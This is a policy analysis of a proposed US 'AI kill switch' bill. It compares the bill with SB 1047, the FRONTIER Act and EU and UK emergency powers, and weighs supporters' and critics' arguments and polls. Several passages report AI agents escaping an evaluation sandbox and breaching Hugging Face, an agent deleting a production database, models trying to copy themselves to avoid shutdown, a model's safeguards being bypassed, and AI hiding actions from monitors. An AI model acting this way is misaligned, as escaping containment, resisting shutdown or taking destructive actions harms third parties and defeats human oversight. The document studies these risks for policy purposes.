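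It is harder to tell whether the bill covers finished models that a company has not released. The definition of covered technology does not require release, so once a developer is covered because of its commercial models, the duty can be read as reaching every sufficiently expensive model it has. However, the bill defines a covered company as a business that operates a technology and makes "such technology" available to third parties, which suggests that coverage is decided separately for each technology. Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) gives the narrower reading, that covered systems are those offered to third parties. The sponsors' summary also refers to a "deployed" model going rogue. Congress should settle the point by adding the words "whether or not released", since developers test their most capable models internally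 before anyone else sees them.

A cloud provider's duties under the bill depend on whether it operates the model. A provider that offers another firm's model through its own hosted service operates a covered technology and makes it available to third parties. If it earns $500 million a year that way, it is probably a covered company with its own duty to be able to stop the model. A provider that only rents out machines does not operate the model running on them, so the bill gives it no duty. The Secretary could not order it to switch the machines off, because an order can go only to "the covered entity at issue". If the customer refused to obey an order, Homeland Security would have to go to court.

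The federal draft requires a company to be able to shut down its covered technology, but does not limit this requirement to copies the developer controls. California spent six months fixing the same problem in SB 1047, which included that limit. If "technology" in the federal draft included every downloaded copy, a developer that sells a hosted version of a model and also publishes the weights could not comply. CISA would presumably adopt California's limit, since the bill directs it to consider how developers make weights available, but open-model developers have reason to want the limit in the statute.

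### Dangers that have not yet become incidents

Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill in the sponsors' press release for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". A similar phrase appears in the bill's list of things CISA must consider when it writes the capability rule, but not in the emergency power, which requires an incident that "has occurred".

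The broad definition of an incident partly makes up for this. If a model hides its actions from a monitor or obtains its own weights, that counts as an incident even if no one has been hurt, and the Secretary could act at once. The limit matters most when the danger comes from people. If testers discover that a model on sale can design a pathogen, no incident has occurred. Theft of the weights by foreign spies is not an incident either, because the definition covers only a model that gains access to them itself. SB 1047 would have counted both theft of the weights and escape by the model itself.

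The sponsors claim that their bill addresses the export-control episode of June 2026, when a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models from everyone. Anthropic said, according to Roll Call, that the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The department lifted the controls later that month. These events do not seem to include an incident the bill would cover. Nobody had reported ten deaths or $100 million in damage, and a model that complies with a user who has bypassed its safeguards is not clearly pursuing a goal of its own. The researchers' discovery may also count as structured testing, which the bill excludes. Homeland Security could argue that a model that helps with hacking against its developer's instructions behaves contrary to them in a "high-stakes context", which is one of the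 bill's examples of lost control. But that would be a weak basis for shutting down a major product, and the Commerce Department would probably still have used export law.

### Whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face breach

The other episode the sponsors cite is OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before they introduced the bill. The draft excludes anything that happens within "red-teaming or other structured testing", and repeats the exclusion in its definition of lost control. OpenAI said the breach "occurred during an internal evaluation which prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation".

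OpenAI's lawyers could build a respectable defense on that sentence. An evaluation with a defined task and a scorer is clearly structured testing. The agents were trying to exploit computer systems because OpenAI had told them to, so their goal was arguably one the developer intended. The exclusion also serves a sensible purpose by letting developers provoke bad behavior in tests without filing a report each time they succeed, and a narrow reading might make them test less. One of the models involved was unreleased and might fall outside the bill for that reason alone, although the other was part of OpenAI's GPT line.

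However, the draft defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment" that "simulates real-world conditions". Hugging Face's servers were real and outside OpenAI's control. The draft doesn't define "other structured testing", but courts usually read a general phrase in light of the specific one beside it, so it should also mean testing that stays within some boundary. On this reading, the exclusion covered the evaluation only until the agents left their sandbox, so it did not cover the break-in. OpenAI had asked the agents to exploit the test's targets and did not want them to attack another company, so the goal they pursued at that point was unintended.

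The inclusive reading seems better. It fits the definition of red-teaming, and the alternative would let a company exempt any disaster that began as an experiment. The sponsors' statement that the bill addresses the breach adds only a little support. The draft predates both Hugging Face's disclosure of July 16 and OpenAI's identification of its models on July 21 (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026), so whoever wrote the exclusion was not thinking of this case.

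A Secretary who has to decide the same afternoon gets limited help from a good argument in court eighteen months later. OpenAI could have petitioned on the ground that no covered incident had occurred, and she might have hesitated to sign an order she expected a court to overturn. Lieu could remove the doubt by ending the exclusion as soon as a system affects computers whose owner has not agreed to the test.

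Even with clearer wording, the bill would have done little in the first days of the breach. The Secretary can issue an order only to a company, and nobody knew which company should receive it until OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. OpenAI's report would not have been due until early August.

### How the federal bill differs from SB 1047

| | SB 1047, as the Legislature passed it | H.R. 9917 |
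|---|---|---|
| Trigger for a shutdown | Conditions in the developer's own published plan | A finding that a covered incident has occurred |
| What must stop | Training, the model, and derivatives, where the developer controls them | Whatever the order specifies, up to the whole system; training not mentioned |
| Who decides | The developer; a court if the Attorney General sued | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
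| Cloud duty | Operators of very large clusters had to be able to cut off a customer's models | None for renting out machines; a provider that sells access to a covered model may itself be covered |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's training compute cost, then 30%, and only after harm or an imminent threat; smaller fixed fines for cluster operators | $2 million a day for lacking the capability; $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions |

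California's SB 1047 was the stronger bill before an incident, while the federal bill, H.R. 9917, is stronger afterward. Under H.R. 9917, a developer that noticed an incident could lawfully leave the model running, file a report two weeks later and wait for an order. SB 1047 would have required the developer to follow its own plan. Congress could combine the two duties by adding a paragraph to H.R. 9917 with SB 1047's written conditions.

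### The bill's progress in Congress

H.R. 9917 went to the House Homeland Security Committee and was still there on November 26, 2026. It had gained twelve cosponsors by October 19, ten Democrats and two Republicans. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes four other bills on AI and cybersecurity that the committee promoted in November. One would give CISA an investigations board with no power to regulate, and another would help federal agencies shut off AI agents on their own networks. None would let the government order a private developer to stop a model.

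Lieu told Bloomberg Government on November 9 that Congress could pass his bill in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. Broadband Breakfast gives January 3 as the last date for a floor vote. If the bill hasn't passed by then, it lapses and Lieu will have to reintroduce it. He will be in a better position to do so, because House Democrats elected him caucus chair on November 18 and his party takes over both chambers in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new Democratic majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Moran will co-chair a new House caucus on AI safety.

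Those majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on December 4 that President Trump resists anything that could hinder the industry and has encouraged it to police itself. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists mandatory kill switches among the ideas with bipartisan support, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain while the parties share power.

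A less visible obstacle is that the bill provides no money for the work it would give CISA. The agency would have to write two rules in three months, receive incident reports, audit shutdowns and advise on orders that could close a product used by millions. In November, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, was already urging Congress to ensure CISA had enough staff and funding for its existing work protecting water systems, hospitals and electric grids, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

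In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass his own kill-switch bill through an expedited procedure. Mark (2026), in *AI kill switch bill is dead*, reported that Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, blocked the attempt. The headline overstates the result, because Kennedy could still pursue the bill through the ordinary procedure and the House bill was never before the Senate.

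### The FRONTIER Act and other bills

On the day Lieu introduced his bill, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The bill mainly covers published safety plans, incident reports and outside audits. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that it would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Disobeying such an order could lead to civil or criminal penalties.

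This power would cover two situations that H.R. 9917 handles badly: training runs and unreleased models, which "development" naturally includes, and imminent risks that have not yet caused harm. But its threshold is much higher. Homeland Security could issue an order at once if an agent had quietly disabled its own monitoring, while Commerce would have to show that a catastrophe was close. If Congress passed both bills as introduced, the two departments could give the same developer different instructions in the same emergency. H.R. 9917 requires Homeland Security to consult Commerce but does not settle whose order prevails.

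The FRONTIER Act has not advanced far either. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a combined AI bill on the House floor in December. Instead, Trahan began to rewrite the bill. The introduced version would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting, but her November 19 outline would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Lieu also opposes federal standards that would prevent states from setting stricter ones, so the rewrite brings the two Democrats' positions closer.

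The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would halt development without waiting for an official to find a risk or an incident. It would stop the training and modification of systems above 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold. Unreleased systems could not go into use. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that both versions remain in committee. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, would make developers submit models to the National Security Agency for review before release. It could keep a dangerous model off the market but is not designed to stop one already running.

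### Powers to order a stop outside the United States

The European Union already has such a power. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can do this even if no incident has occurred. It can first evaluate the model, and it can also open a structured dialogue with the provider and accept binding commitments instead. These enforcement powers have applied since August 2, 2026.

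Although the Act uses the word "request", a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of the maximum American penalty for defying an order. The European power comes from product-safety law, however, and concerns a model's availability on the market. It would suit a model that proved unsafe over several weeks better than an agent that had escaped control and had to be stopped immediately, and it would poorly suit a model that a developer is still testing in-house.

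Britain's general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, lets ministers make regulations, including bans on specified activities, when an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Ministers can act once an emergency is "about to occur", which is earlier than Homeland Security could act under Lieu's bill. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. A minister could probably use them to order a British data center to stop running a model. But the Act does not require developers to have built the means to comply with such an order, and a minister would have little power over a model served from American machines.

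## The case for requiring a shutdown capability

Supporters of a shutdown requirement point out that no federal law makes frontier AI developers keep the ability to shut down their systems. At least one developer already has this ability, since Anthropic withdrew two models from every customer in June 2026, but the law doesn't require it to stay that way. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), a press release from Ted Lieu's office, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group the Alliance for Secure AI, argues that nothing guarantees a company can stop a system that malfunctions, causes serious harm or slips out of human control.

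Without a legal requirement, a developer may lose its ability to shut down its systems. Suppose a company runs its internal agents on three rented clouds, each managed by a different team. The security staff can stop any of the agents, but only if someone has kept a list of where they are running. A legal duty to maintain the shutdown capability would require the company to keep that list current.

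Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, argues that the other safeguards are not good enough to make a shutdown switch unnecessary. He draws three lessons from the Hugging Face breach: advanced models will do anything to complete a task, a sandbox built to contain one failed, and the model acted without malice, so a model that someone had given bad intentions could do worse. Lieu thinks agents lack common sense. If he sends his son for milk with $4 and the price has risen to $5, his son comes home without milk rather than robbing a bank. He also cites an agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April while trying to fix a mismatched credential.

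The breach is the better example because it involved tens of thousands of actions, which left time for someone to intervene. An off switch helps with a deleted database only if a person is watching when the deletion starts. Lieu's argument also assumes that the switch would still work after the sandbox had failed. That assumption is reasonable for a switch that cuts off inference or revokes passwords, since neither depends on the sandbox, but it is weaker if the model has copied itself elsewhere. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, says in the same press release that models have tried to copy themselves in controlled tests to avoid being shut down. His evidence supports building the switch early and out of the model's reach, but it is also a reason to have other safeguards as well.

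### Building the switch before the emergency

A developer could probably stop inference on its own machines without much preparation. Other parts of a shutdown, such as contracts with hosting companies and backups for hospitals or utilities, take months to arrange. A developer can't arrange them in time if an agent is already emptying bank accounts.

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have set the earliest deadline by requiring developers to have a shutdown capability before they began training a covered model. This fit his view that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Steinhauser likewise praises Lieu and Moran for confronting the problem "before a crisis forces the question".

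In an interview with CNBC, which his office reposted as *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu said the need for a switch arises later, once a model is complete and turns out to have a dangerous flaw. He said his bill would not slow down how companies build models, and he compared it to crash testing. The comparison makes the bill sound stricter than it is, because the bill does not require developers to test even the switch.

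The argument for preparing early supports requiring developers to be able to shut down their systems, and it would be just as strong if officials had no power to give companies orders.

### Competition between developers

Competition may also keep developers from maintaining an adequate shutdown switch voluntarily. A company bears the whole cost of backups, drills and careful record-keeping, while much of the damage from a runaway agent falls on outsiders, as it did on Hugging Face. A rival that skips the work can release its model sooner. If the law binds every large developer, none of them falls behind the others by complying.

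People inside the industry describe a race. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Jason Wolfe, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that no one company or country could solve the problem alone. But neither remark is about off switches, and neither man gives an example of a developer omitting one to save time.

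Having a shutdown capability probably costs a developer much less than using it. A company loses revenue while its models are off, and some of its customers will move permanently to a competitor. Competitive pressure is therefore a stronger argument for rules about when a company must shut down its models, such as SB 1047's written conditions or a government order, than for a rule that only requires the capability.

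Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, another group that endorsed the federal bill, thinks a switch is good for business. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he says in the press release, a comparison Lieu also makes. Beall expects developers who can monitor and shut down their agents to release products faster, enter higher-stakes markets and win customers their competitors can't. A bank, for example, might let an agent draft payments but not send them until it knows someone can stop the agent within seconds.

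If Beall is right, developers should want to build good switches even without a law, which seems to conflict with the claim that competition discourages them. Both can be true because a bank, for example, will pay to protect itself from losses but not to protect strangers. Developers would therefore build switches that satisfy customers but neglect the risks to everyone else. A bank also can't easily tell whether a switch works as advertised. A legal standard could solve that problem, but only if someone checks compliance and customers can learn the result, and the federal bill guarantees neither. Lieu and Moran would make Beall's argument much stronger by requiring a yearly drill with a published result.

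Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used the image of a brake more broadly when he told the BBC in June that the AI industry "has a gas pedal, but it doesn't have a brake pedal". He was asking for more government policy on the ability to control AI development, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), a news story reposted by Lieu's office. A switch that stops one company's faulty product would not provide that control over the whole industry.

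### A power written for the purpose

Congress could accept all the arguments above without giving the government any new authority. *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, MacKenzie's statement for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists the companies' duty and the federal power separately. The federal power needs its own justification, and most of the bill's supporters offer one. Connor Leahy, who directs the American branch of the campaign group ControlAI, says in the sponsors' release that the government must be able to shut AI systems down when they threaten national security. Chaudhry asks for both "the technical means and legal authorities" to deactivate them. Both assume that a company might refuse to act, or might consider a danger to the public less serious than the government would.

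Lieu's argument is more practical. He notes that when the government intervened in June, it used an export law that was "never designed for AI emergencies" and that gave it no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. He concludes that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure". The premise is that officials who believe a model is dangerous will use whatever law is available, so Congress is choosing between a power with limits and an improvised one. The June intervention makes that hard to dispute. Even a developer that dislikes federal control might prefer a statute that defines when the government can intervene, requires a proportionate response and lets the developer challenge the order.

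This argument only partly supports the bill. The bill's emergency power probably would not have covered the June episode, so the Commerce Department might have turned to export law anyway. To replace that kind of improvisation, Congress would have to let the Secretary of Homeland Security act on some dangers before an incident. The episode also supports better controls inside companies, since Anthropic could have cut off fewer people if it had been able to sort its users by nationality.

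Lieu also argues from other products. Factories, subways, power grids and jet skis can be shut down, and the owner of a stolen iPhone can erase it remotely. In these examples the operator or owner decides when to use the control, so they support requiring developers to have a shutdown capability. He then cites the federal agencies that remove contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars from the market, which is precedent for letting the government order a shutdown. Congress could require the capability without giving an agency that power.

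### What the polls asked

Lieu says that 86 percent of voters support requiring AI companies to maintain a shutdown capability, and the press release describes them as supporting "this exact kind" of capability. The figure is from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters conducted on June 10 and 11, 2026. The survey ended the day before the Commerce order and a month before the Hugging Face breach, so neither event could have affected the result. Support was 88 percent among Democrats, 86 percent among independents and 83 percent among Republicans. Support was lower, at 74 percent, among voters under 35.

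The statement they agreed with, published in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), was "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems." It does not mention a company, a law, a cost or a government order, and the institute acknowledges that the question did not specify a mechanism. In the published order, the question follows a statement that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI, which may have encouraged agreement. People also tend to agree with statements of this kind when given no alternative.

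The sponsor has a stake in the subject. TIME described the AI Policy Institute in 2024 as a nonprofit that advocates a more cautious approach to AI, and in the institute's *New Polling* (2026), Beall calls its surveys "our polling". The respondents came from online panels that people choose to join, and the reported margin of error of 4.2 points does not account for differences between those people and other voters.

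A second poll comes from the Future of Life Institute, another of the bill's supporters. Its *AI Principles* (2026) reports a survey of 1,004 likely voters on February 19 and 20, also conducted over web panels. This poll is more useful than the first because it included one question about shutdown with a counterargument and one without.

| Poll | What respondents considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
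| AI Policy Institute, June | A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems | 86% agree, 6% disagree |
| Future of Life Institute, February | Mechanisms that let operators promptly shut powerful systems down | 83% agree, 3% disagree |
| Future of Life Institute, February | Human control with a dependable off switch, or more independence for AI because strict controls slow progress | 77% to 11% |
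| AI Policy Institute, June | Government testing for national-security risks, with arguments from supporters and critics | 59% support, 23% oppose |

The last question is about a different policy, but it is closer to the decision Congress faces because it includes a government role and an objection. If a pollster described the federal bill the same way, support would probably fall well below 86 percent but remain a majority.

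Independent pollsters have found similar worries using other questions. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research center, about eight in ten adults said it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20, 73 percent worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, and most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 percent support independent safety standards for AI companies.

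Those findings make it more believable that the advocates' polls reflect a real desire for control, but none of them is about an off switch, and they offer little evidence about who people think should control one. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), an academic survey of 1,330 people conducted in February and March, 52 percent wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI, 15 percent wanted the states to, and 33 percent were not sure.

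Poll answers also depend heavily on the alternatives offered. Common Dreams reports a Data for Progress poll in which 68 percent of likely voters backed the bill by Senator Sanders and Representative Casar to pause advanced development and ban superintelligence. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between a temporary ban on more powerful systems and required safety measures, only 21 percent chose the ban. Lieu can fairly tell colleagues that voters are unlikely to punish them for supporting a kill switch, but the 86 percent figure doesn't show that voters want Homeland Security to operate one.

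### A safeguard or a first step

The bill's supporters disagree about what it would achieve. Steinhauser expects it to help humans remain able to say stop "no matter how capable these systems become". That is a large claim, because the bill would require companies to maintain controls but could not ensure that they work on a system far more capable than today's. Leahy calls the bill "a great step in the right direction" and says more work is needed on the risk of human extinction from superintelligent AI. Anyone who expects such a system to outwit the people who can shut it down has to want limits on building it.

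The Future of Life Institute's survey included principles that went further than the bill. Seventy-six percent of respondents agreed with barring AI systems designed so that they can copy themselves or resist shutdown. Sixty-nine percent agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. Beall, by contrast, wants the bill to help American AI "accelerate", and Moran says AI should keep advancing. Supporters who want faster deployment and those who fear superintelligence can all vote for a shutdown requirement, but they will disagree about the next bill.

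The bill's sponsors don't treat a kill switch as sufficient. Moran had introduced a separate AI Incident Reporting Act in late June, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu is drafting another bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Lieu told CNBC that the kill-switch bill as written would not affect open-weight models, although the draft doesn't expressly exempt them. He called them "a difficult problem" because the company that released such a model can no longer fix it.

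## The case against a mandated kill switch

The main critics of H.R. 9917 object to a law that requires an off switch, or to an official who could order a company to use it. They don't argue that developers should run AI systems nobody can stop. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made that case in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), four days after Lieu introduced the bill. Two days later, the Washington Examiner published *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an op-ed by Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen, who write as lawyers and technologists. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, lists it as an affiliate's work. *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an op-ed on the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, makes the most technical argument. Its writer is friendlier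 to regulation than Thierer and would make adversarial testing mandatory. The trade association NetChoice attacked SB 1047 in 2024.

### A weakness required by law

The CyberScoop critic calls a required shutdown control a backdoor, meaning a weakness that engineers build in on purpose. Attackers will look for it, and defenders will have to guard it for as long as it exists. Congress would also be telling every attacker that American systems have one.

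The op-ed's precedent is the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt phone calls and data. The chip sent a "Law Enforcement Access Field" with each encrypted call, which investigators could use to recover the key. According to the op-ed, researchers found a flaw in 1994 that let unauthorized people exploit this access. But the best-known flaw found that year, by the cryptographer Matt Blaze, instead let users forge the field so that investigators couldn't decrypt their calls. An outsider had shown that the government's control didn't work, which is a reason to demand drills and outside testing for a kill switch, neither of which H.R. 9917 requires.

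Clipper also gave the government a way into other people's conversations. H.R. 9917 gives it no password and no connection to a developer's machines. The Secretary of Homeland Security sends an order, and the company's staff carry it out. The CyberScoop critic concedes part of this difference, since Clipper threatened the secrecy of messages, whereas a kill switch threatens the availability of a service. But a company that hosts a model can already turn it off, and so can a thief with the right administrator's password, so for hosted models the law would mostly regulate an existing weakness. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported in September that AI companies were already building emergency brakes.

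A shutdown mandate could make it easier for an attacker to take a model offline. Suppose a developer runs a model on three clouds, and a different team has to stop it on each one. To prepare for a federal order, the developer builds one console that stops all three at once. An intruder or an angry engineer who gets into the console can then cut off every customer within a minute. The developer can require two people to approve a shutdown and keep the console off its ordinary network, but each precaution would slow a shutdown in a real emergency. CISA could use its voluntary standards to advise developers on balancing security against speed.

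An attacker might not need to break in to cause a shutdown. They could send a message that appears to come from Homeland Security, orders a shutdown and mentions the $20 million daily penalty. H.R. 9917 has no procedure for confirming that an order is genuine. This gap is easy to close. CISA and each developer could exchange named contacts in advance, and the developer could call back on a known number before acting.

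The backdoor objection is stronger against controls built into computer chips than against a developer's shutdown console. An attacker can buy a chip and study it, and the manufacturer can't easily repair a hardware flaw after shipping. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns that anyone who learned to exploit a security mechanism in exported chips might use it to attack the same chips in American government and military systems. The developer keeps control of its console and can change it after an attack.

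The CyberScoop critic describes the Chip Security Act, a separate bill meant to keep advanced chips from foreign adversaries, as mandating a kill switch. That is at least an overstatement. *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's defense of the bill, quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring one. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law objects more narrowly that the bill would have the Commerce Department assess whether to add further mechanisms, possibly including a kill switch.

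The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' control over their software, has a different worry about who controls the switch. FOSS Force's *The FSF's Warning on AI Kill Switches* (2026) relays a post by the foundation's campaigns manager, Greg Farough, about a California study of shutdown requirements. Farough accepts the idea of a kill switch but doesn't want AI companies to control it, and he doesn't trust even an independent organization to verify it. Christine Hall, the article's author, takes him to mean that only the person using the software should be able to activate the switch. That would protect users from interference by the vendor but wouldn't help the victim of a user's agent. In the July breach, OpenAI was both the developer and the user, so Hugging Face would have had to wait for OpenAI to activate the switch whether developers or users controlled it.

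### Services that depend on the model

Bambauer and Nguyen open with a scenario in which a rogue AI has disabled air traffic control, is attacking the electricity grid, and has changed the passwords on its own servers, so a shutdown might not work. They also claim that a kill switch would create new dangers for critical infrastructure. If banks, water systems and power companies come to run on a few frontier models, shutting one down could cause the kind of failure the law is supposed to prevent.

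The June export-control order gave a small preview of a forced shutdown. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), the order ended on June 30, eighteen days after it began, although a limited group of vetted users got Mythos 5 back on June 26. CEPA, a think tank that works on relations between Europe and the United States, points out that customers had no warning or transition period and that the order hurt cyber defenders, who lost the models along with everyone else. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that a shutdown could disrupt work overnight if officials trigger it too aggressively or without clear standards. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, another security company, expects small firms to suffer most, because they are more likely to depend on the same frontier models and have less money to pay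 for several.

Supporters can reply that the June outage was so wide because Anthropic lacked a precise control. If a developer can suspend one account or one pattern of use, as H.R. 9917 would require, it has less reason to stop the model for everyone. A hospital that can't function without one vendor's model could also lose it to an ordinary outage or the vendor's bankruptcy, so it needs a fallback with or without this law. The reply is weaker when the fault is in the model itself, because suspending individual accounts won't help if every customer's agent behaves in the same dangerous way.

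Neither SB 1047 nor H.R. 9917 would make developers arrange backups for services that depend on their systems. SB 1047 at least required someone to consider the effect on services such as hospitals when deciding on a shutdown. H.R. 9917 leaves that to CISA when it writes the capability rule. The Secretary's order, which could come months or years after the rule, has to be proportionate only to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident.

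Read literally, that phrase covers the damage the AI is doing but not the damage that shutting it down would do. A Secretary facing an agent that is emptying bank accounts could stop a model that emergency dispatchers also use, without considering the effect on dispatch. A court might hold that an order can't be proportionate if the Secretary ignored the harm it would cause, but Congress should not leave this to a court. It could require the Secretary to consider dependent services before signing an order, except where the delay would lead to deaths.

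### Political and commercial abuse

Thierer calls a government kill switch over any communications technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". Critics can point to how the government treated Anthropic in June. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), gives two accounts of the dispute. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had got past Fable 5's safeguards, that the result amounted to a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

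On Anthropic's account, the order was at best an overreaction, and Rozenshtein gives reasons to suspect a vindictive motive. The administration had already tried to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, it reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. These facts don't establish such a motive, but a company in that position can't easily rule it out. The trusted partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it. A less friendly company could report a competitor's flaw in the hope of an order, since even a short shutdown would send customers elsewhere.

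Congress had a similar argument over the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act, which Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced in June 2010. The bill would have let the president declare a cyber emergency, after which Homeland Security could have ordered the owners of critical networks to take protective measures. Opponents called it the "internet kill switch". The sponsors answered that a 1934 communications law already gave the president broader powers in wartime and that their bill would limit them. Lieu now makes a similar argument about export law. After Egypt's government cut off most of the country's internet in January 2011, the senators reintroduced the bill with an explicit statement that no official could shut down the internet. It didn't pass, which Reason attributes partly to fears that central control would threaten speech and create a single point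 of failure.

H.R. 9917 is narrower than the 2010 proposal, because an order against one developer leaves its competitors' models and the rest of the internet running. But an order under H.R. 9917 has no expiry date, whereas emergency measures under the 2010 bill would have lapsed after 30 days unless the government renewed them.

The bill's safeguards are also weaker than they look. The audit checks whether the company obeyed the order, not whether the Secretary was right to issue it. The report to Congress must explain the finding, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and doesn't require anyone to publish it. The officials whom the Secretary must consult serve the same president. The federal appeals court is therefore the only independent body that can undo an order, and it would apply a definition of "covered incident" so broad that an official who wanted to punish a company could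 probably find one.

Thierer's worry about free speech has a firmer basis in a less conspicuous clause, which requires developers to be able to suspend any account, user or "use pattern" that the company or the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of a covered incident, a violation of law or a violation of the product's terms of service. The clause doesn't require a company to suspend whomever the Secretary names, but one that wants federal contracts might not refuse. Terms of service often restrict political uses such as mass-produced campaign messages, so an administration could use the clause to complain about its opponents' accounts even when there is no emergency. Congress should delete "or the Secretary" from the clause, since the emergency power already covers real incidents.

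Supporters' best answer is Lieu's point about improvisation, since in June the government acted by letter and didn't publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein, who criticizes the June order, also wants Congress to set standards and a process. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complain that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who decides, what shuts off and when that is justified. H.R. 9917 makes clear who decides, but it sets a poor standard for when a shutdown is justified. Limiting each order to seven days unless a judge extends it would remove much of the danger, because an official could then disrupt a business for a week but not close it.

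### Foreign customers

The CyberScoop critic asks what foreign government will want to run American AI agents if their makers must keep a remote kill switch. Many foreigners were asking this before the bill existed. Two days after the June order, Kohli (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* ("sovereign AI" means models that a country controls itself), told Indian readers that a model that businesses around the world had built their work on had disappeared overnight. CEPA found Europeans angry and Chinese competitors gaining ground. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported unease among developers and their customers about how readily the government would intervene.

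Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have answered a legitimate security concern or may have been disproportionate, but that nobody should take it for a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. The distinction may not reassure foreign buyers much, since they lose access to the model either way.

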